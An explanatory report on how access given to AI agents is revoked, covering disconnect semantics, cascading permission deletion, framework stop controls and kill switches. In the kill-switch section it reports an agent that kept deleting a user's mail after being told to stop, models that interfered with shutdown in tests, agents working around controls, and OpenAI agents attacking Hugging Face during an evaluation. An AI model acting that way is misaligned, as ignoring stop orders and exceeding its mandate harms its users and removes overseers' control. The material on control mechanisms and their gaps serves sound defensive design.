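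3. **The accounts.** Every outstanding message must end in a recorded acceptance, rejection or expiry. Without this step, two companies could both truthfully report that they had no work left while a message was on its way from one to the other.
4. **The verdict.** A separate program checks the evidence and returns one of three results. *Quiescent* means that the old authorization can't cause any new effect at the registered services. *Not quiescent* means that the program has found something still live. *Indeterminate* means that evidence is missing or contradictory.

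The system never changes either of the last two results to "quiescent" because of a timeout. If Tomas has also authorized the agent, it may continue only after the system explicitly switches the agent's remaining work to his authorization.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases:

| Test | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Late effect accepted after the agent acknowledged the cancellation |
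| Cut without a fence | 1 | Late effect accepted; not quiescent |
| Cut and fence | 2 | Late effect rejected; quiescent |
| Restart, or a process with outdated records | 2 | Late effect rejected; quiescent |
| Work switched to another owner's authorization | 1 | Work continued; quiescent |
| Effects accepted before the fence, with receipts | 1 | Quiescent |
| Unfinished work, or a message in transit | 2 | Not quiescent |
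| Service that can't be inspected, or a missing fence | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Repeated and conflicting requests for a certificate | 1 | Exact repeat got the same certificate; conflicting ones rejected |
| Only part of a required joint authorization | 1 | Rejected |
| Evidence that names an unregistered message | 1 | Rejected |
| Attempt to reopen a finished message | 1 | Rejected |

All 17 outcomes matched what Zhu and Wang had specified. The first three rows are the most informative, because the same kind of late effect got through after a cancellation and after a cut, and only the fence stopped it. A separately written checker confirmed all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered. But the tests used dummy effects and no real mail provider, queue or token server, so they support the protocol's logic but don't show that real companies could run it.

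The result also assumes that every path by which the old authorization could cause an effect is on a register, which is a demanding requirement. If a registered service can't provide the evidence, the verdict is "indeterminate", which at least warns Ana. An unregistered path, such as an API key that Ana copied into the agent's settings months ago and forgot, is more dangerous because the program could return "quiescent" while the path still works.

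The assistant service couldn't run this protocol alone, because the mail provider and the booking company would also have to set up fences and issue receipts. If either of them never does, the verdict may remain "indeterminate" permanently.

### What revocation cannot undo

Revoking access doesn't recall messages an agent has already sent or erase what outsiders learned from them. Zhu and Wang state that their guarantee doesn't cover undoing earlier effects or erasing information. Griffiths and Wade likewise did not try to stop authorized users from copying data for others.

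Copies can also stay inside the assistant service. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can survive after an agent loses access to its source. If agent A has saved a summary of Ana's mail in a notes file, revoking the agent's permission to read mail does not delete the summary. To remove it, the service would need a record of which files contain information from her mailbox.

An agent also needs access to undo its actions. If agent B has booked a flight but not yet a hotel when Ana revokes its permissions, it can't cancel the flight. Ana has to cancel it herself or grant the agent a new permission to do so. If there is no immediate danger, she could pause the agent and review its finished and unfinished work before revoking access. In an emergency, she should revoke access first and sort out the trip later.

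### Revoking one task

Ana may want to end agent B's work on her conference trip but let it keep sending her weekly newsletter. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' picnic example, Alice should be able to cancel the picnic planning and end every permission for it at once without affecting her other tasks. A standard revocation request can't do this because it names a single token, so the application has to keep its own record of which tokens belong to which task.

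Keeping that record is difficult because tasks and tokens rarely match one to one. If agent B uses one token to send mail for both the trip and the newsletter, revoking it stops both. The trip may also involve tokens from the mail provider, the calendar provider, an airline and a hotel. The service has to revoke each separately, and if a provider's server is temporarily down, the service must assume that the token still works and try again. Helpers may also have joined partway through. According to Chen and colleagues, there is no standard way to end the authority of a whole group of agents in one step.

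Labelling permissions when granting them helps with revoking them later. Griffiths and Wade let users attach a label to a grant, which recipients could carry forward when they passed the permission on. Revoking the labelled grant then removed the later grants with the same label, even if the person who made them still had the permission from another source. Ana's assistant service could do something similar by getting a separate token for each task and storing the task's name with every permission and handover. That would work within the service, but the airline and the hotel wouldn't know what the label meant.

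Some permissions also serve two tasks. If agent B reads Ana's free times to plan both the trip and a dentist's appointment, cancelling the trip shouldn't stop it from finding a time for the dentist. The service would have to record that both tasks use the permission and revoke it only when neither needs it. This is VERA's rule, applied to tasks instead of owners.

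## Why must disconnecting an account clear every delegated permission?

Suppose Ana disconnects her mailbox from the assistant service. Three of her four permissions depend on that connection: agent A's permissions to read and to draft mail, and agent B's permission to send it. The service should delete all three. If she later connects a mailbox again, no agent should be able to use it until she grants a new permission.

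This rule comes from product documentation, most clearly AgentValet's *Disconnect a platform*. AgentValet stores credentials for AI agents. When a customer disconnects a platform, such as a mail service, AgentValet removes every agent's permissions on that platform, and the customer must grant them again for each agent after reconnecting. OpenWork Labs' *Disconnect connector account* also describes an operation that cleans up all records associated with a connection.

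No standard appears to require that disconnecting an account clear every delegated permission. The OAuth revocation standard covers tokens at the authorization server, but not the permission records that a client keeps for its own agents. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) says that a newer proposal, Global Token Revocation, distinguishes a successful request from a completed revocation. That proposal also deals with the issuer's tokens, however. South comes close, recommending that a firm retiring an agent remove it from every access control list so that no orphaned privileges remain. Ana's case differs because the account is being removed rather than the agent.

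### What a "Disconnect" button may remove

Disconnecting can affect three things, and a product may remove one and leave the others:

| What there is to remove | Where it is | What can happen if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tokens | At the mail provider, which accepts them | A leaked copy works until it expires |
| Stored credential | In the assistant service's vault | The service can keep renewing its access |
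| Permission records | In the assistant service's database | Agents regain access when Ana reconnects |

Permission records that survive a disconnection are the hardest to notice. Once the service has deleted the credential, agent B can't send mail even if its permission to do so remains. A tester who disconnects the mailbox and asks agent B to send a message will see the request fail and may conclude that disconnecting works correctly.

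*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, warns that an agent can hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, and that usually no mechanism detects this. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority.

### How old permissions come back

Suppose Ana disconnects her mailbox on 1 March, and the service deletes the tokens but keeps the three permission records. On 20 March she reconnects it because she misses agent A's summaries. The service stores new tokens and finds the old record for agent B, so agent B starts sending mail that afternoon. Ana clicked "Allow" on her mail provider's page, but that page named only the assistant service, so she never decided to restore agent B's access.

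The result could be worse if she connects a different mailbox, such as that of a sports club where she is treasurer. If the service applies "agent B may send mail" to whichever mailbox is connected, agent B can now write to the members in the club's name.

People routinely switch accounts like this. 1Password's *Disconnect an integration* explains how to reconnect its SaaS Manager under another username. Gumloop's *My Agent Says an Integration Is Read-Only or Not Connected* mentions switching accounts and adding scopes as common reasons to reconnect.

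On Gumloop, a platform for building agents, the effect of reconnecting an account depends on what an agent's setting refers to. Reconnecting creates a new credential record with a new internal ID. An agent set to "Use Specific Account" still points to the deleted ID, so its requests fail until someone picks the account again. An agent set to "Use Personal Default" uses whatever account is now the default.

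The first setting is safer but confusing, because the agent may paraphrase the error and tell the user it has read-only access. The second is more convenient, and Gumloop recommends it if the new account is the default, but it can give an agent access to an account that nobody chose for it. A newer guide, Gumloop's *Revoke and Reconnect a Connector*, tells users to reattach the connector to the agent after they reconnect. This is closer to AgentValet's rule.

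New scopes can also change what an old permission allows. If Ana connects her mailbox for reading only, the record "agent B may use the mailbox" lets the agent read her mail. If she later reconnects with a scope that covers sending, the same record lets the agent send mail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends fresh approval or a new scope whenever an agent's set of tools grows, even if its code hasn't changed.

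### Disconnecting in the right order

The assistant service could disconnect Ana's mailbox like this:

1. It marks the connection as "disconnecting" in its own records. From then on the vault refuses every agent's request for the mailbox, and nobody can add a permission.
2. It asks the mail provider to revoke the refresh token, and the access token too if the provider allows that.
3. It deletes its stored copies of the tokens.
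4. It deletes every permission record that depends on the connection.
5. It cancels scheduled jobs and pending approvals that involve the mailbox.
6. It tells Ana what it has done and what it could not confirm.

The first step protects Ana even if the mail provider takes an hour to answer. Each step should also be safe to repeat, so the service can start again if it crashes halfway.

The service has to revoke a token before deleting it, because it revokes the token by sending it to the provider. If the service deletes its only copy first, a leaked access token would still work for up to an hour, and a leaked refresh token for up to 30 days if the thief could also pass as the assistant service.

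Composio connects agents to outside applications. Its *New Endpoint* (2026) warns that when a developer deletes a connected account, Composio removes its own copy of the credentials, but the tokens may still work at the provider until they expire. Composio therefore tells developers to revoke the tokens before deleting the account.

Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* describes a product that enforces this order by letting users delete only connections they have already revoked. AgentValet's documentation lists removal from the vault before revocation, which can still work if the software keeps the token in memory until it has sent the revocation request.

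Composio accepts a revocation request only if the connection's status is active or already revoked. If a developer first changes the connection to another status to block new use by agents, Composio will reject the request to revoke its tokens. The developer can avoid this by keeping the block in the assistant service's own records.

Cognee's *Disconnect* says that a failed request to the provider must not delay the local disconnection. This is sensible, since Ana wants her agents stopped now. But if the service also deletes the token, it can't retry the request later. It could instead move the token to a separate store that only the revocation program can read, and delete it when the provider confirms the revocation or the token expires.

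### Cancelling work that is waiting

Disconnecting an account should cancel agent B's scheduled jobs as well as delete the credential. The jobs would fail without the credential, but they could run later if the account is reconnected. *Nexus* (2026), a preprint about running agents across cloud services and devices, reports an experiment that suggests this risk. The researchers replaced an Android device's credential on the server and queued a command to open the device's settings. In each of six runs, the device stopped synchronizing, and the command did not complete during the ten-second observation period. When the researchers paired the device again, all six original commands ran.

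Nexus was working as intended, since its users may want interrupted work to resume, and each command expired after only 120 seconds. The test was also small, with six runs of a harmless command. But if agent B has a newsletter queued for next Monday and Ana reconnects on Sunday, resuming the queued work would send it even though she thought she had stopped it.

Pending approvals can cause similar trouble. Ana's phone may still show a request from before the disconnection, and tapping "Approve" after she reconnects shouldn't trigger the old action. *Disconnecting*, from the domain name company OpusDNS, says that each of the company's approvals works once and expires within minutes, so disconnection leaves none to revoke.

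OpusDNS also warns that disconnecting an agent does not pause or cancel a bulk job it has already submitted, so the customer has to deal with that job separately. Zhou and Zhang point out that once another company has accepted a request, stopping its effect requires that company's cooperation. It may also require a working credential, for example to cancel a message that the mail provider has agreed to send at noon. Except in an emergency, the service should list such jobs and let Ana choose which to cancel before it revokes anything.

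### Letting the database enforce the rule

A database constraint can clear the permissions no matter which program deletes the connection. If application code has to delete them instead, a developer who later adds a second way to disconnect, such as an administrator's bulk tool, might forget to include that code.

Here is how the permission table might look in SQL, a common database language:

```
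CREATE TABLE permission (
  agent_id       BIGINT NOT NULL,
  operation      TEXT   NOT NULL,
  connection_id  BIGINT NOT NULL
    REFERENCES connection (id)
    ON DELETE CASCADE,
  PRIMARY KEY (agent_id, operation, connection_id)
);
```

The "REFERENCES" line is a *foreign key*, which requires every permission to point to an existing connection. "ON DELETE CASCADE" makes the database delete a connection's permissions when the connection is deleted.

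Suppose Ana's mailbox is connection 17 and her calendar is connection 18. When the service deletes connection 17, the database deletes the three mailbox permissions in the same transaction, so either the connection and all three permissions are deleted or nothing changes. Agent B can still book meetings because that permission points to connection 18. If Ana reconnects her mailbox as connection 42, the new connection starts with no permissions. The foreign key also stops a slow program from adding a permission for connection 17 after the service has deleted it.

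The constraint has no effect if the service marks a connection as disconnected but keeps the row. Many services want to keep such rows for their history. Elastic, for example, shows revoked connections for 90 days. A service that keeps them must delete the permissions explicitly and give every new connection a new ID. If the service reactivated row 17 when Ana returned, any permissions still attached to that row would work again.

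The service should keep log entries when it deletes the permissions, so that Ana can still find out what agent B sent before she disconnected the account. This means storing them in a table that the cascading delete doesn't affect. AgentValet adds an entry to its audit log for each disconnection.

Gumloop's specific-account setting suggests an alternative to deletion: keep the old permissions, pointing to an ID that no longer exists. They are harmless only if every program that reads them checks the ID correctly. A later data migration might also "repair" the broken links by attaching them to Ana's new mailbox, which can't happen if the permissions have been deleted.

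### Reporting what remains uncertain

A constraint works only inside one database. A larger service may run several *gateways*, checkpoints between the agents and their tools, each with its own copy of the permissions. Liu, Yu and Zhang tested what happens when some gateways don't receive a revocation. They set up two receivers, each passing revocations to its own four gateways, and then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways.

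Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it looked complete from the sender's side. But of 225 calls in total, the four cut-off gateways let through all 112 assigned to them. This happened in all 30 rounds, and again in 30 rounds on a second set of machines. With the link working, no calls got through. The 50% failure rate reflects how the researchers assigned the calls and doesn't measure how often such faults occur.

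Another test used an AI agent that could react to each result. When revocation reached the gateways, they denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. When revocation did not reach the gateways, 344 of the agent's calls got through, and 145 of the resulting actions changed files or data.

The assistant service should therefore wait for each gateway to confirm that it is blocking the old permissions, and tell Ana about any that haven't. Her report might look like this:

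| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| New requests | Blocked at 10:05 by 7 of 8 gateways; no answer from one |
| Refresh token | Mail provider confirmed revocation |
| Access token | Provider can't revoke it; expires at 11:00 |
| Stored credential | Deleted |
| Permissions | 3 deleted |
| Scheduled jobs | 2 cancelled |
| Hotel booking | Already with the booking company; outcome unknown |
| Pending approvals | 1 cancelled |

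Composio's revocation reply is a useful example, but only in part. It lists the tokens revoked during that request, because some providers can't revoke one or both kinds of token. Cognee's reply has a single field, "disconnected", which doesn't show whether the provider has cancelled the token or still accepts it.

### How products differ

The same button can mean very different things:

| Product and action | What ends | What can remain or return |
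|---|---|---|
| AgentValet, disconnect | Stored credential and all agents' permissions, plus the provider's token where possible | A token that the provider can't revoke |
| Composio, delete | Composio's copy of the credentials | Live tokens at the provider |
| Composio, revoke | The tokens that the provider can revoke | Any token it can't revoke |
| Nylas, remove | The entry in local settings | A valid grant on Nylas's server |
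| Nylas, revoke | The grant and its cached tokens | The user can reconnect |
| Notion, revoke | One member's active tokens for one client | An enterprise-managed client can log in again |
| Elastic, revoke a connection | One user's session with a client | The client's registration; the user can reconnect |

Nylas provides software that connects applications to people's mailboxes. Keshari's *Revoke an AI Agent's Email Access* explains the difference between two of its commands: "remove" only drops the connection from the local settings, while "revoke" ends it on the server. Keshari recommends listing the connections again afterwards as proof that access has ended. The list shows that Nylas no longer has the connection, but since it comes from Nylas, it can't independently confirm what the mail provider has done.

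Notion's *Revoke an MCP client connection* warns that revocation is temporary for a connection the employer manages centrally, because the client can authenticate again. Revoking deletes the tokens but leaves the employer's policy in place, so access can return without anyone deciding to grant it. To prevent this, the administrator also has to set access to "denied", which blocks all of that member's enterprise-managed access to the workspace.

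Deleting copied data is a separate matter from clearing permissions. Mistral AI's *What happens to my data if I disconnect a Connector?* says its assistant keeps no persistent copy of mail or calendar content from its simple connectors. Its "Knowledge Connectors", for services such as Google Drive, store an index of files. If one employee disconnects, the index stays because colleagues may still use it. If an administrator disconnects the service for the whole organisation, Mistral schedules the index for permanent deletion.

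Ana might also disconnect the account on the provider's website. Digital Surge's *Disconnect AI Agent* describes this for a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange revokes both of the agent's tokens, so the agent loses access at its next request. But the exchange can't delete permission records held by the company that runs the agent, which may learn of the disconnection only when a request fails.

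Even then, the assistant service can't determine whether Ana revoked access or was just away for 31 days, because OAuth uses the same error for revoked and expired refresh tokens. The safe response is to suspend the permissions and ask her to confirm them when she next signs in. AgentValet offers a separate "reauth" option for expired tokens. A service with such an option should check that she has signed in to the same account, or she could attach old permissions to a new mailbox.

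### Smart homes and crypto wallets

Smart-home companies faced this problem before AI agent developers did. The owner of a smart lock can share it with a guest through the manufacturer's app, and the guest can link the lock to a voice assistant. When the owner removes the guest, the manufacturer must also stop the guest's voice assistant from accessing the lock.

Several smart-home manufacturers didn't clear every delegated permission when a user lost access to a device. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Authorisation inconsistency in IoT third-party integration*, bought one device from each of 19 platforms. They checked whether a guest could still control the device through Google Assistant, Amazon Alexa or IFTTT (a service that automates tasks) after the owner stopped sharing it, and whether a previous owner still could after the device changed hands and the new owner reset it.

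Eight of the 19 platforms failed at least one of the two tests. Six of the 14 platforms that could be tested for what happens when the owner stops sharing failed that test. On every vulnerable platform, the old access lasted for at least the 60 days of the experiment, and on one it included the view from a camera. The new owner couldn't see or remove the old link. All the manufacturers have since fixed the flaws.

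The second situation resembles Ana's club mailbox. The reset removed the previous owner from the manufacturer's records but left the permission he had given to the voice assistant, so that permission then applied to a device that belonged to someone else. The researchers recommend that the new owner gain control of every permission when ownership changes, and that the app show owners all the permissions they have granted.

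*Shattered Chain of Trust*, a 2020 study by Yuan, Jia and colleagues, found that former tenants and employees could regain access to devices such as smart locks. The team examined ten smart-home clouds and found five serious flaws, according to Dark Reading's *Security Gaps in IoT Access Control Threaten Devices and Users*. Each company had designed its own way of passing on access and made assumptions that the others didn't know about. The companies fixed the flaws or scheduled fixes, but the general problem persists. A 2026 preprint, *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning*, describes a case in which the manufacturer's cloud removes a user but the device still accepts that user's commands.

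With crypto wallets, disconnecting an app and revoking its permissions are separate steps. To use a *dapp*, an application that runs partly on a blockchain, a user first connects her wallet to it. She may then approve it to move some of her tokens (units of a digital currency). The blockchain stores that approval, so disconnecting the wallet doesn't cancel it. MetaMask's *How to disconnect a wallet from a dapp* warns users that a disconnected dapp may still be able to move their tokens.

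Such an approval can cover a user's whole balance. Coinbase tells its users that approval requests are usually for unlimited access, and *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022), a study of these approvals, found that applications often make unlimited access the default to save users trouble. The study recommends approving only the amount needed and building revocation into wallets. According to MetaMask's *How to revoke smart contract allowances/token approvals*, its wallet now has a page where users can see and revoke their approvals, but a user who clicks only "Disconnect" can still lose her money.

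### When a person or an agent leaves

Firms need the same procedure when an employee leaves. Elastic warns that removing someone from the identity provider doesn't automatically revoke the connections that person made, so an administrator has to revoke them by hand. Keshari suggests storing each connection's ID when the user creates it and revoking the connection as soon as the user disconnects, since a nightly clean-up could leave the agent with access for hours.

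When an agent leaves, the firm also has to delete every permission that names the agent, across all accounts. A second foreign key, from each permission to the agent it names, can enforce this.

An AI agent is harder to retire when it shares credentials. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, written from the perspective of the compliance company Sprinto, describes an agent that shares a token with two other automations. Nobody can say which of the token's permissions belong to the retired agent, and revoking the token would stop the other two automations. The article recommends recording when the firm disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the last action came after the identity was disabled, something is still using the agent's access.

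It also warns about work that other systems rely on without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent keeps a customer's record up to date, and a separate program reads that record every Monday to prepare a renewal quote. After someone deletes the agent, the program keeps sending quotes based on old information. Before a disconnection, AgentValet shows how many agents will lose access. A list of those agents and their scheduled jobs would be more useful.

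South distinguishes revoking an agent's access from *de-provisioning* the agent, which permanently removes its identity and entitlements. If a firm only revokes a compromised agent's access, the agent may keep its registration and its trusted links to other systems. But deleting too much can also do harm. Keshari notes that deleting an agent's account destroys any mailbox the agent has of its own, while revoking its access to a user's mailbox leaves that mailbox intact.

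### Do owners lose their settings?

Clearing every permission is inconvenient. Ana has only three to restore, but a firm with 40 agents and three permissions for each would have 120. Some products make owners rebuild even more. Hyperproof's *Disconnecting a connection* says that disconnecting loses the connection's configuration. *Disconnecting an app account*, from the automation service APIANT, says that users who reconnect have to turn each automation back on by hand. People who expect this much work may put off disconnecting an account they no longer trust.

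Before the service deletes Ana's old permissions, it can copy them into a proposal, which the vault never uses to decide whether to allow a request. When she reconnects, the service shows her the proposal: "Agent A read mail and drafted replies. Agent B sent mail. Which of these do you want to allow for this mailbox?" It should name the mailbox so that she notices if she has connected the club's. Nothing takes effect until she approves it with the same proof of identity as for any other grant.

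A single "Restore everything" button would undo most of the benefit of clearing permissions. If Ana disconnected her mailbox because of agent B's strange messages, she could let agent B back in with one careless click. The service could instead leave the boxes for sending mail and making payments unticked, and omit any agent it had paused for suspicious behaviour. To restore such an agent, Ana would have to add it herself.

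For a short break, such as a week's holiday, she can pause both agents instead of disconnecting, which keeps their permissions on record. The switch a firm's administrator uses to turn off Gmail delegation works the same way. The service should label each button with its effect, for example "Pause: your agents keep their permissions" and "Disconnect: your agents lose their permissions".

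## Does a kill switch stop an agent in the middle of a task?

Pausing an agent or disconnecting an account changes what the agent is allowed to do next, but an agent halfway through a task might continue. Suppose Ana asks agent B to move Thursday's meeting to Friday, which means canceling Thursday's meeting, booking Friday's and writing to six guests. If Ana sees it going wrong after the first step, she needs a *kill switch*, a control that immediately halts a running agent regardless of its permissions.

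A "Stop" button can act in several places, because an agent is spread over several computers. One program runs the agent's loop of planning and acting. The language model that makes the decisions often runs on another company's machines. The agent also needs credentials, a network connection and outside services that carry out its requests.

### Five places to stop an agent

| Where the stop acts | What it halts | What can keep going |
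|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | The loop that plans steps and calls tools | Tools already running separately, helpers on other computers, scheduled jobs |
| The model | New decisions | The program, and any actions the model has already asked for |
| Its credentials | New requests, once the provider rejects the token | The program, and requests made with other credentials |
| Its network | Everything it sends out | Changes to local files, and work that other companies have accepted |
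| The point where an effect is accepted | Effects that have not yet passed that point | The program, and effects at services without such a check |

If the model has already output instructions to send six messages, the program can send all six without running the model again, so stopping the model may be too late to prevent them. Cutting off the network stops any unsent messages, but it also stops the program from reporting which ones it sent.

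The last row is closest to what Ana cares about, because if the mail provider, or a checkpoint in front of it, refuses agent B's messages, it hardly matters whether the program is still running. But, as with Zhu and Wang's fences, every service the agent can reach needs such a check. The assistant service should therefore block new effects first, then end the program, and then revoke the tokens, since revocation can take up to an hour to work.

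### Why the switch must sit outside the agent

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for AI agents, kept deleting its user's mail after the user told it to stop. An instruction typed into a chat is a weak kill switch because it reaches the model as more text. The program may not deliver it until the current step has finished, and the model may not prioritize it over the task, so the agent can keep going even if it isn't resisting the instruction.

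Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* reports that some AI models have also interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests. After an incident with its own agents, OpenAI wrote that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can now work around technical controls.

The kill switch has to work without the agent's cooperation, and the agent must not be able to change it. If agent B can run commands on the computer that hosts the switch, it might end the switch's program or edit its settings. The switch should run under a separate account, with credentials that agent B cannot access.

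### Four promises that stop controls imply

Most developers build agents with a *framework*, a code library that runs the agent's loop, calls its tools and offers controls for approval, cancellation and time limits. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Khan also built the fix it proposes.

Khan argues that the names and documentation of these controls imply four promises:

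- *Approval*: while a run waits for a person's decision, none of the actions under control goes ahead.
- *Rejection*: an action that the person rejects never happens.
- *Resumption*: each action happens at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- *Cancellation and timeout*: once the framework reports that the run has stopped, nothing further happens.

No framework formally guarantees all of this, so Khan describes a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves the developers to decide which cases are bugs.

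The tests used no language model. Khan wrote small programs with a fixed plan, in which each "action" only added a line to a log. The log showed whether the action came before or after the pause, the rejection, the cancellation or the deadline. Khan defined in advance what would count as a failure and got the same results in at least three separate environments:

| Framework | Action completes during an approval pause | Action repeats after resuming | Action completes after cancellation | Action completes after a timeout |
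|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | No result | Yes, on a separate thread | Reports the timeout only after the action completes |
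| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five failures in the first column come from four independent designs.

The first failure could occur in agent B when the model requests two actions at once, cancelling Thursday's meeting and emailing the six guests. The assistant service requires Ana's approval for mail to more than five people, so the framework holds the message for her approval. But it pauses only that branch of the work, and the cancellation goes ahead while she reads the request. When she rejects the message because Thursday suits everybody after all, the agent has already cancelled the meeting.

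To find out when this happens, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval. All 577 actions that could run in the same step as the approval request went ahead during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval in the plan. The pause takes effect only when the current step ends. Ana can't prevent the failure by answering faster, because the other action has finished before the framework can receive her answer.

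The second failure comes from how LangGraph resumes work. It reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, so if that step sent a message before asking for approval, it sends the message again. Three of the other frameworks save finished work and don't repeat it.

Whether cancellation works depends on how the tool and the framework are built, which Ana can't see. Some Python tools contain points at which the framework can interrupt them, and these tools stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. A tool that runs on a separate *thread*, a strand of work inside the same program, has no such points, so it finishes its job even though the framework reports that it has cancelled the run. In LangGraph.js, even tools without a separate thread kept running. Ana could see "Stopped" on her screen while the agent's tool goes on to send another message from her mailbox.

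The frameworks differ most over time limits. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from outside, and the actions still completed after the limit passed. OpenAI's SDK rejects a time limit for any tool that it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient for developers but avoids offering a limit that the software can't enforce.

Developers might hope that sturdier software solves the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system for long-running programs that records each finished step. It didn't repeat completed work, even after a forced restart. But an action still completed while another part of the program waited for approval, and a cancelled tool stopped only if it regularly checked in with Temporal. (Temporal's documentation doesn't promise that waiting in one branch will pause the others.)

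### How often do models trigger the failure?

An action can slip through during an approval pause only if the model asks for several things at once. Khan gave four models three tasks that tend to provoke this, and ran each task 100 times per model on LangGraph. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action completed while the run was waiting for approval:

| Model | Runs in which an action slipped through |
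|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

That is 18%. Khan chose the three tasks because they were likely to trigger the problem, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often agents fail in daily use. Over a broader set of ten tasks, GPT-4o combined a consequential action with harmless lookups in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

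The test program also always put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, so the action ran despite the pause every time the model combined the calls. According to Khan, a pause does stop its own branch. If a service attached the approval to the consequential action itself, only the lookups in the same plan would run during the pause. The danger is greater when a plan contains two consequential actions and the approval covers only one, as in Ana's case.

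On ordinary benchmark tasks, the models mostly made changes one at a time. Khan examined 431 turns by GPT-4o and a Claude model from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. In 71 of them, the model asked for a change that would need approval, and it never combined one with a lookup. GPT-4o combined two or more changes in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did. Khan concludes that the models' habits usually hide the gap.

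Those habits depend on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent parts, such as publishing software and announcing it, the model requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are fairly common. In τ-bench, 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks require at least two changes. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may combine actions more or less often. An assistant service that relies on its model to take one action at a time could lose that protection when it switches models.

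Khan also searched public bug reports and found 13 that directly described failures of stop controls. They covered repeated work, cancellations that didn't take effect and problems with handling several approvals at once. None described an action that went ahead while someone was still deciding whether to allow it, so the tests are the only evidence of that failure. Users may not notice when it happens.

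### A gate that every effect must pass

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that sits between the agent's tools and the outside world. Before a tool does anything consequential, it has to ask the gate, giving the run and a fixed name for the action. For agent B's cancellation of the meeting, the gate would work like this:

1. If Ana has stopped the run, the gate refuses.
2. If it has already released "cancel Thursday's meeting" in this run, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
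3. If Ana has rejected that action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until she decides. Otherwise it releases the action.
5. The tool cancels the meeting only after the gate has released the request.

The first check takes priority over approval. If Ana stops the run and then accidentally taps "Approve" on an old request, the gate still blocks it. A thread that keeps running after the cancellation may continue computing, but it can't produce an effect. Lookups don't go through the gate, so agent B can keep reading free times while the message waits.

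With the gate in place, no action that should have been blocked went through in a matching set of 1,200 live runs. To check that the gate didn't block legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench tasks with immediate approval. It released all 20 changes that the agent submitted, with a typical delay of about a millisecond.

These results hold only if every effect passes through the gate. Connecting a tool to the gate takes 22 lines of Python, but a developer has to find every tool that can change something. If she forgets the one that deletes mail, it still runs, bypassing the gate, and nobody gets a warning. Khan therefore also ran the tools in an environment where the operating system let them connect only to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which a developer will notice. Changes to local files need separate restrictions.

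The gate also has to detect repeated requests. If agent B's software gives the same action a new name at each attempt, the gate treats every attempt as a new action, and a message can go out twice. If two different actions share a name, the gate blocks the second, which is annoying but safer than repeating an action.

Each approval decision must carry a code that only someone with a secret key can compute, so an agent without the key can't approve its own request. A tool that can't reach the gate must not act, so a broken gate stops Ana's agents until somebody repairs it.

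The gate is a small program, but random tests during development found a sequence of requests that made it release the same action twice. Khan fixed the bug, checked a model of the gate's logic with mathematical proofs, and ran millions of test operations on the actual code. These checks are unusually thorough for a preprint, but others have yet to show how well the gate works in a large company, where finding every tool would be the hard part.

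A gate can't recall what it has already released. If it releases a payment at 10:05:00 and Ana presses "Stop" a second later, the payment may already be on its way to the bank. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about containing faults among many agents, describes a gateway that shortens the period in which a stop comes too late for devices such as lamps. The gateway checks each command again just before sending it to the device, and a stop order can't arrive between that check and the record that the command has gone ahead.

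### Stopping the model from outside

OpenAI has built a switch that acts on the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research infrastructure and can stop them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), a report from November, explains the steps:

1. A research job registers with Control Room and receives an ID, which is linked to an approved *safety case*, a documented argument that the job is safe to run.
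2. The job attaches the ID to every request for model output.
3. Before the software that runs the model answers, it checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses permission, and the job gets no more output.

The job's program keeps running and can keep sending requests. Control Room stops new decisions but not actions the model has already requested.

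An agent can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop. This is because the system stores earlier permissions for a while instead of checking each one again, which would be hard at OpenAI's volume of traffic. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. An agent that acts every ten seconds, like agent B in the earlier example, could act up to four times before it stopped.

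The 35 seconds also don't include the time somebody takes to decide to intervene, which may be much longer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. According to Zhan and colleagues, monitoring had flagged unusual activity among the agents earlier, but its significance wasn't apparent and the run continued. A faster switch wouldn't have helped then, because nobody had decided to use it.

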